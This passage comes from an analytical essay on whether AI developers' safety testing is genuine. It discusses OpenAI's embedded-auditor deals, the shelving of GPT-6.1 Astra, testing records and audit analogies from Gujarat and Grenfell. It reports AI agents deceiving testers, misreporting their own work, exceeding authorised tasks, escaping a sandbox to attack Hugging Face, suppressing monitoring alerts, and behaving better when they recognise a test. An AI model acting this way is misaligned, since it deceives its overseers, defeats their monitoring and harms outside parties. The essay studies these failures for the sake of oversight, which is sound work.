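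OpenAI gives a different account. It says a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that their conduct included a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In the statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company adds that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the breach was, since it generally keeps employment matters private.

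These statements don't settle whether the stated reason was a pretext. The test from Percy Green's case would compare the three researchers with other OpenAI employees who gave outsiders similar material. If those employees kept their jobs, the company's explanation would look weaker. The many researchers who work with outside groups are a relevant comparison only if they shared similar material, which nobody outside the company can check. In the blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observes that most outsiders who discussed the dispute believed the researchers. He says this is to be expected given OpenAI's track record, so their belief may reflect the company's reputation more than evidence about this case.

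The dismissals could affect later audits even if OpenAI was right to make them. Employees who know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, but don't know what those colleagues did, have a reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible. The researchers said in their letter that former colleagues had already become afraid. If auditors then hear no complaints in interviews, they can conclude less from that than before.

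Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. The next month, OpenAI chose METR as one of four organisations for its first phase of embedded assessments, though on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

### The November agreements

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what each evaluation needs, assessors may get access to saved versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, and technical documents, and may talk with the responsible staff. OpenAI calls this "deep access". It also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September.

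The most detailed public terms are for Apollo Research, which will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims they will assess: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The material for the first stage includes records of how OpenAI intervened in training.

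Those records matter because a finished model may show no trace of a problem that was visible halfway through training. For this reason, Apollo Research argues that outsiders should examine whole training runs, including how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer that noticed a model deceiving its testers might fix the cause or train the model until the visible signs disappeared. The final model could look equally good either way, but the training records might show which the developer had done.

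METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. It also plans to test the company's monitors again, but the two were still discussing the scope in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to find and fix problems during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to supplementation, in the terms used earlier, than to checking a claim. Transluce, another evaluation organisation, will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough.

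Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest candidates. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if someone who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

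The choice of interviewees can decide what an audit finds. Suppose 40 people work on the invented developer's tests, and four of them know that a manager dropped a test because of its score. An auditor who interviews ten of the 40 at random has about a 70 percent chance of meeting at least one of the four. If the company picks the ten, the chance could be zero, even if the company isn't hiding anything. It might choose team leaders who have dealt with outsiders before, while the four who know are junior testers.

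Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though again not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which is an improvement on the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

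Suppose a tester tells the assessors about the dropped test. They look for a log to confirm it but find none, because the first run was informal. They ask the company for an attestation, and it declines. Readers then learn that the company wouldn't confirm something, and have to decide how much that means.

How strongly a refusal suggests that safety testing is cover depends on how often honest developers also refuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that readers start with a 20 percent chance that the testing is cover, and that companies using it that way refuse 40 percent of the time. If honest companies refuse only 10 percent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of cover to 50 percent. If honest companies refuse 30 percent of the time, because their lawyers object to attesting to anything involving confidential work, the chance rises only to 25 percent. Broad grounds for refusal therefore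 help companies with something to hide, even if honest companies asked for them.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Several safety researchers said the November terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read staff messages on the company's internal Slack. She asked people to imagine an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Korbak wrote that Altman's promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

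Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, used the documents to make a similar argument. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had outlined in October. At that time, METR wrote that independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

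Apollo has asked for more access than it received. It had said that truly independent scrutiny requires employee-level access, including to training data and evaluation records, El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos* reports. It describes the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing important safety claims. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices and the studies are valuable, especially since nobody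 forced OpenAI to arrange them. But he thinks the terms don't meet Altman's promise.

The critics have the better case about the promise, because someone who can't read the company's messages or speak freely to colleagues doesn't have an ordinary employee's access. The terms may still be good enough for much of what the assessors set out to do. Apollo's four claims are about models, and the right material for testing them is saved versions of a model, training data and computing power. An interview or a message could point the assessors to something they had overlooked, but they could then check it by experiment.

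The same terms are poorly suited to questions about the company's purpose. No experiment on a model can show why managers cancelled a test or what they said when a score came in high. That evidence is in messages, unplanned conversations and decision records, and the November terms restrict the first two most tightly. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff across departments and see records of decisions at their second level, but would give them continuous access to relevant internal communications only at the third. Apollo's pilot has the length and some of the technical access of the second level, but its agreed scope is much narrower than the whole-company view Brundage and colleagues have in mind.

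Courts may eventually obtain material that assessors can't. California sued OpenAI the week of the announcement, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is an allegation about purpose. A lawsuit can bring internal messages into evidence, as the Vioxx lawsuits did with Merck's documents, but usually years after the decisions were made.

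Infobae reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results of its safety tests to decide whether a model is ready for release. Of the November projects, this one bears most directly on what the tests are for. Transluce can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

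## What AI developers' testing records show

Access helps only an auditor who knows what to look for. Five signs in a developer's records suggest that a testing routine serves safety:

1. Managers fixed the thresholds before anyone saw the scores.
2. Testers worked hard to bring out what the model can do.
3. Bad results led to something, such as a delay or a new safeguard.
4. The developer replaced tests that had stopped telling it anything new.
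5. Public claims about testing match what staff do.

All five bear on whether test results could change the developer's decisions. Each has honest exceptions, such as a sincere developer moving a threshold after finding that it measured the wrong thing. Outsiders also know only part of any real case, and the public facts usually fit both an honest explanation and a cynical one. An auditor can usefully ask which further record would distinguish between them.

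### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan because of internal test results. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with little supervision in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work.

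According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. These goals conflict because a persistent agent looks for ways around obstacles and may find one that nobody has approved.

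On the most obvious reading, a bad result had a real consequence. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. That was an awkward time to have no new flagship to show. In the earlier calculation, the chance that a routine was cover fell from 20 percent to 2 percent if it had caused a costly delay.

But the delay may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so the company had a commercial reason to hold it back. It also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. And it was under heavy public scrutiny, having announced three days earlier that it was pausing some work on its most capable models. The decision may still have been sincere, but these pressures make it more likely that an insincere company would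 have done the same, so the delay is weaker evidence of sincerity.

The pass marks would be the best records for telling these readings apart. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the press reports don't include their names. An auditor would ask which they were, what score OpenAI required on each, when it set that requirement, and how earlier models had done. If OpenAI had set the marks months before and had never released a model that missed them, the routine was probably working as described. If OpenAI had released an earlier model that missed the same marks, something other than the score must have changed by September. An internal sales forecast would also help, since it would show what managers thought they were giving up.

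Jain also said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for releasing models to users. That leaves open how high the bar is for models that stay inside the company. An auditor should therefore find out whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after OpenAI shelved it, and what the model was allowed to do.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

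The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies, criticized the change and urged Anthropic to reverse it. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". The institute has campaigned for pauses since 2023, so its disapproval is unsurprising, but the panel still gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. The report credits the company with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to third-party audits.

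The case for the condition is that a company that pauses alone may not prevent much harm. For the invented developer, releasing a flagged model led to an average loss of 14 units, and holding it led to a loss of 5. If there is a 50 percent chance that a rival will soon release a model that causes the same harm anyway, holding the flagged model prevents only 7 units of expected harm, which is still more than the 5 lost by holding it. If the chance is 80 percent, holding prevents less than 3 units, and a developer that cares only about total harm would release the model. The break-even point is about 64 percent.

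So a sincere company could favour the condition. The dispute depends largely on that percentage, and the company estimating it profits from a high figure. The calculation also assumes that two dangerous models do no more harm than one, and that a pause has no influence on rivals. If one company's pause made it easier for others to stop, or for a government to require them to, these figures would understate the value of a unilateral pledge.

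Anthropic also deserves some credit for changing the policy publicly. A company that had stopped believing in its pledge could have kept it and found an excuse to break it when it applied. Publishing the new rule brought Anthropic's claims closer to what it was prepared to do. A cynic would say that the pledge earned the company trust while it didn't interfere with its plans, and that managers removed it when it looked likely to delay a product.

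The timing makes this worth checking, because METR was evaluating Claude Mythos Preview by March, within weeks of the new policy. Mythos was much more capable than earlier models, and the Future of Life Institute describes it as finding thousands of previously unknown software flaws without human guidance. An auditor would compare the dates of the policy's drafts with the dates of the first internal test results for Mythos. A draft from well before those results would support Anthropic's good faith. If serious drafting began only after a score that would have triggered a pause under the old rule, the company moved a threshold because of a result. There is no public evidence that this happened. The auditor should also look for a written estimate of what rivals would do, made before anyone knew what Anthropic stood to lose from the answer.

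### A week to test GPT-4o

A company can also keep a safety pledge in place but leave too little time to honour it. The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

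A week of testing may be enough, because many capability tests run automatically and testers who expect only a small improvement over the previous model can reasonably concentrate on what is new. The party invitation looks bad, though firms often plan events they are willing to cancel. A less charitable interpretation is that OpenAI had already decided to launch, so the tests could only produce paperwork.

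An auditor could ask what would have happened if a test had gone badly on the sixth day. A plan for delaying the launch that named someone who could order the delay would suggest that the date was provisional. Emails in which managers treated the date as fixed, or evidence that testers dropped slow experiments to fit the week, would suggest that it wasn't. The auditor could also compare the testing time with that for earlier models, as in the employment test. Complaints about haste continued after GPT-4o. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, mention that developers sometimes test under significant time constraints, citing a 2025 newspaper report that OpenAI had cut its testing time.

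### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, City & State PA (2026) reports. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. METR's investigators concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

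California sued OpenAI on 16 November over this and similar incidents. OpenAI had said publicly that it tested models under robust monitoring in secure environments. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

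No court has ruled on these allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It adds, in a statement printed in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

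NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems breaking in where they shouldn't. This supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is hard and widespread. It doesn't answer the charge about OpenAI's public claims, because a company can overstate its control over a problem that other companies share.

Testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try, so California's complaint that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards while training and experimenting on models is weaker than it looks. Serious elicitation does make a test more dangerous to run, and the developer has to compensate with stronger containment and closer monitoring. An auditor would do better to ask whether OpenAI's containment and monitoring kept pace with the models it was testing.

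NPR reports that after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This could happen to an honest company. Its researchers might have thought of the missing monitoring only in hindsight, or might have been building it when the agents escaped. In either case, the company would have followed its routine in good faith, but the routine would have been ineffective. The lapse would look much worse if researchers had asked for the monitoring in the spring and a manager had refused to save time, while the company kept assuring the public that its oversight was strict.

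The deciding records would be the researchers' requests and the replies they got, with dates. An auditor could also compare OpenAI's written policy with the test runs its monitors covered. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. If so, the gap would resemble the one between Japan's whaling plan and its catch, and the auditor could find it without reading anyone's private messages. The state also cites access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, so it matters when anyone at OpenAI first noticed that access.

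### Counting escapes

California says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases reported by the company, not confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as losing control and how many test runs it conducted.

A developer can even record more escapes because it monitors better. Suppose agents escape 100 times at each of two developers. One has good monitors and finds 80 of the escapes, while the other finds 10. The first developer would look eight times worse to a regulator who saw only the totals, and an auditor who penalized it for the higher total would encourage developers to stop looking for escapes.

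The developer's response to each case is more informative. An auditor could list the 80 incidents in date order, with the cause of each and the fix that followed. The bad results had little effect if agents got out through the same kind of weakness in the fifth case and the fiftieth. If each weakness appeared once or twice and then disappeared, staff were probably learning from their mistakes. California says it has been unable to do this analysis because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state and will continue to.

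The public record shows some change after July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have been offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, another company had to tell OpenAI that something was wrong. The alert is fairly good evidence that monitoring had improved, at least for that run, but an auditor would want to know what happened between the alert and the stop. Staff may have spent the time confirming that the alarm was real, or waiting for someone with the authority to end an expensive run.

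OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, the pause ended on 1 October, six days after the company announced it. Six days might be enough to close one gap in a network, or the pause might have lasted only until the news coverage faded. A list of restart conditions written on the first day, with proof that OpenAI had met them, would make clear which it was. Boone mentions that in early October the company disclosed that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but if its staff already knew about the problem when they restarted training, they should have to explain why they thought it was safe.

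### What published test reports leave out

Most readers have to judge AI developers' safety testing from the reports they publish with their models. Reed and colleagues examined how much three of these reports, all from spring 2025, disclose about tests for chemical and biological dangers. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked them against STREAM, a list of the details that outside reviewers need. Usually at least two researchers scored each test separately, and all three then settled disagreements as a group. They also invited the companies to comment.

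For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports gave at least some of the recommended information about one or more tests. Individual tests were documented much less fully. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report. In OpenAI's o3 report, one test of laboratory protocols met 11 of 20, and a set of long-form questions about biological risk met 8 of 22.

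No report met the other seven criteria, three of which relate directly to the signs of purpose. No report fully described how testers elicited the model's abilities, so readers can't tell how hard the testers tried. None showed a sample question, even for private tests. Anthropic's report, for example, describes a set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers can't tell whether they test factual knowledge or the kind of planning an attacker would need. No report stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities.

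That last gap makes it hard for outsiders to see whether the company set its thresholds beforehand. A developer may well have done so. OpenAI uses what it calls "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but readers couldn't find how the results would combine into a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal more risk than expected, and remain free to revise it. They don't ask for a rigid formula, since experts may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

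The Gemini report shows how an accurate report can still mislead. It compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models, which made the model look like a modest improvement on each test. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison is rough. Still, the comparison with experts would give someone worried about biological weapons a very different picture from the comparison with earlier models.

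In the other example, the version of a test that OpenAI used may have stopped separating strong models from one another. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about troubleshooting laboratory work. In the version it used, each problem had one correct answer to pick. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent.

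The dates don't support the suspicion that OpenAI chose the version that hid the improvement, because SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out. OpenAI's later choice of version would be better evidence of its motives. A developer that wants to know what its models can do would switch to the harder version once it learned of the problem, or explain why not, while one that prefers scores that show no improvement would keep the old version and say that it needs comparable scores.

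Reed and colleagues' findings are weak evidence of any one company's motives. All three reports left out the conditions that would have changed their conclusions, and an omission that everyone makes has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The omissions may also be innocent, since a full account of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues propose that developers give such details to an independent third party, who could then publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice. Their study covered only three reports, chosen from among the most detailed of the time, and their overall impression is that reporting has become more detailed since.

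The Future of Life Institute found gaps later in the process, in who acts on test results. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The institute found no procedure at xAI, the developer of the Grok models, that links a crossed threshold to a decision about release. It relied on public documents and a survey that xAI didn't answer, so xAI may have an unpublished procedure, which an auditor with internal access could quickly check.

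### When the model recognises the test

A developer could show all five signs, with nobody at the company doing anything wrong, and still get an uninformative result because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test and adjust its behaviour. Suppose the invented developer builds a scenario in which an agent makes a mistake and has a chance to hide it from the user. The testers work hard on the scenario, and managers have agreed to delay the release if the agent lies. But the setting is a little too neat, and the agent's reasoning identifies it as a test. The agent reports its mistake, the developer records a clean score, and customers get a model that might lie to them in the same situation.

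A model can recognise a test and behave better during it without planning to deceive anyone. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains evaluation awareness as a side effect of general reasoning ability, since a model that can work out its own circumstances is better at many tasks. The model may also have learned in training that test-like situations call for good behaviour.

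Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning to measure how considering that it might be in a test affected its behaviour. When they removed passages in which the model considered this, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 percent to 24.2 percent. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5 percent to 18.6 percent. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. An outsider who can only send prompts and read answers couldn't have run the experiment.

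A model can also register that it is being tested without writing this in its reasoning. Anthropic looked for signs of such unspoken awareness in the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found it at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for awareness that the model put into words. An auditor who searched only the written reasoning would have missed most of this awareness.

In the earlier example, if half of the dangerous models recognised the test and behaved well, it would catch 40 percent of them instead of 80, and its value would drop from 1.03 units per model to about 0.27. If more than about two thirds did, a flag would no longer be worth acting on. These figures assume that the false alarms stay the same. The developer's logs, thresholds and signed approvals would look the same in all of these cases.

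The possibility that a model recognised a test casts much more doubt on good results than on bad ones. Misbehaviour still gives the testers information, as when GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work, but a clean result might mean either that the model is honest or that it noticed the test. This is a particular problem for alignment assessments, which try to show that a model won't act against people's wishes. A developer can show that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it once, but to show that it won't do something in ordinary use, the developer has to argue from its behaviour in tests, which the model may be able to tell apart from ordinary use.

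Developers have some ways to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and certain kinds of bad behaviour increased somewhat. The higher rate may not be the true one, because altering a model's internal activity could change its behaviour in other ways. But a company that tests only for show would have little reason to look for a worse result, and even less to publish it. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools that developers use on their own models. Its business is testing models for deception, so it would benefit from that access, but the experiment on o3 is a good argument for its position.

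Evaluation awareness also gives an insincere developer easy cover. The developer can test the model without suppressing its awareness, report the good scores accurately, and blame the state of the science if anyone objects. A sincere developer without the tools to suppress it would publish the same scores. The auditor should therefore ask whether staff also ran the test with the awareness suppressed, whether they did so before the release decision, and which of the two results the people who approved the release saw.

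## How often auditors catch staged compliance

An auditor can ask for all the right records and still miss a testing routine staged for the audit. Audit reports don't show how often this happens, because an auditor who misses something reports a clean result. Counting the misses requires a second, independent examination of the same company to compare with the audit. Audits of frontier AI developers are too new for such comparisons, but researchers have made them for factories, and official investigations elsewhere have exposed what earlier reviewers missed.

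### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The rules looked strict on paper, since the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

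In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different audit system. Regulators, auditors and factories had all told them that the existing reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

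The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for the new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
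3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

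Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were over it. Auditors placed 73 percent of factories between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent there. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to put it just under the limit, where it would pass without looking suspiciously low.

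The table covers all the pollutants together. Its percentages follow from the researchers' statistical estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Auditors' figure as a share of the colleges' figure | 35% | 86% |

Auditors paid by the factory therefore reported at most about a third of the violations, and auditors under the new system reported most of them. Both shares are maximums, because some readings that auditors reported as over the limit may have been under it when the colleges measured.

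Most of the gap between the auditors' and the colleges' compliance figures must have come from how auditors reported. Factories might have caused some of it by switching on their filters for the day of the audit, since they knew the date in advance. Factories in both groups had the same notice, and those in the new system had more reason to use it, but the gap still shrank by about 80 percent.

The auditors knew how to measure pollution, but the old system gave them little reason to report what they found. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one.

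### How the factories responded

About six months after the last audits, the colleges measured pollution again. Factories in the new system emitted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, and capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate by about half. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

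The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's power. When readings were just over the limit, fewer than 10 percent of its actions were that severe. Making audits more honest changed behaviour at the factories where a bad report was likely to be expensive.

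J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own research centre, puts the reduction at 28 percent and says it covered air and water pollution, but the original article found no clear reduction in air pollution. The summary also reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a factory.

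Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because factories in the new system got random assignment, pooled pay and repeat readings together. The accuracy bonus started later, and reported pollution then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with factories under the old system. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't introduce it at random, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible.

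They argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who earn more but face no checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. Repeat readings do little if factories can still hire auditors known for leniency. Random assignment also does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. An AI regulator that copied only the cheapest part might get none of the benefit.

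The result about incentives should apply well to AI, because a developer that chooses its assessor can also decline to invite that assessor back. The method of checking applies less well. The colleges used the same instruments as the auditors, and their readings could be treated as the true values. A second team testing an AI model might get a different score because it was better or worse at elicitation, and neither score would be the true one. The experiment tested whether auditors reported a factory's pollution honestly. It didn't ask them to judge why a factory ran its filters, which would be closer to the problem of detecting cover.

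Repeating audits at random also works poorly in a small industry, for the same reason as sampling release decisions at random. With six audits a year and a 20 percent chance of repeating each, there would be about a 26 percent chance that none would be repeated that year. It would make more sense to repeat part of every audit.

### The fire tests behind Grenfell Tower

In June 2017, a fire spread through combustible cladding and insulation on Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. Manufacturers had put these products through fire tests and certification. The public inquiry's final report in 2024 concluded that "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers was a "very significant reason" why the tower had dangerous materials on its walls, according to Inside Housing's *‘Systematic dishonesty’ by product manufacturers ‘very significant reason’ for Grenfell’s deadly cladding*.

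Celotex made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. In 2014, it tested a wall containing its RS5000 foam at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatised in 1997. According to The Independent, the inquiry found that the wall also contained two sets of fire-resistant boards and that Celotex arranged this with BRE's "complicity". Celotex then used the result to market the foam without mentioning the boards. Housebuilder's *Grenfell Tower tragedy result of decades of failure* describes the inquiry's wider finding that manufacturers used "deliberate and sustained strategies" to manipulate tests and misrepresent the data.

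BRE hosted the test in its laboratory, so it could inspect the wall. But the inquiry said that BRE had "sacrificed rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests". Inside Housing's *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed* reports that the inquiry also criticised the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certified building products. It found that the BBA was incompetent and too willing to accommodate customers, which made it an easy victim for dishonest manufacturers.

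Arconic, which made the cladding panels, denies misleading any certification body or customer. Celotex says it reviewed the testing and marketing of RS5000 after the fire and promptly gave the results to the inquiry, LBC reports.

In an AI audit, the equivalent of the extra boards would be a stricter filter that customers don't get. An auditor can guard against this by comparing the tested system's configuration with the released system's, item by item. The comparison is technically simple, but the auditor must be willing to tell a paying client that the test doesn't count.

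We can't tell from Grenfell how common such failures are. The inquiry examined these products because people had died, and it had legal powers to obtain evidence. Nobody has done the same for a random sample of products that never caught fire.

### An aircraft safety case that nobody read

Reviewers can also approve an inadequate routine when hardly anyone is trying to fool them. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the aircraft was acceptably safe. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by a general belief that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was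 safe anyway.

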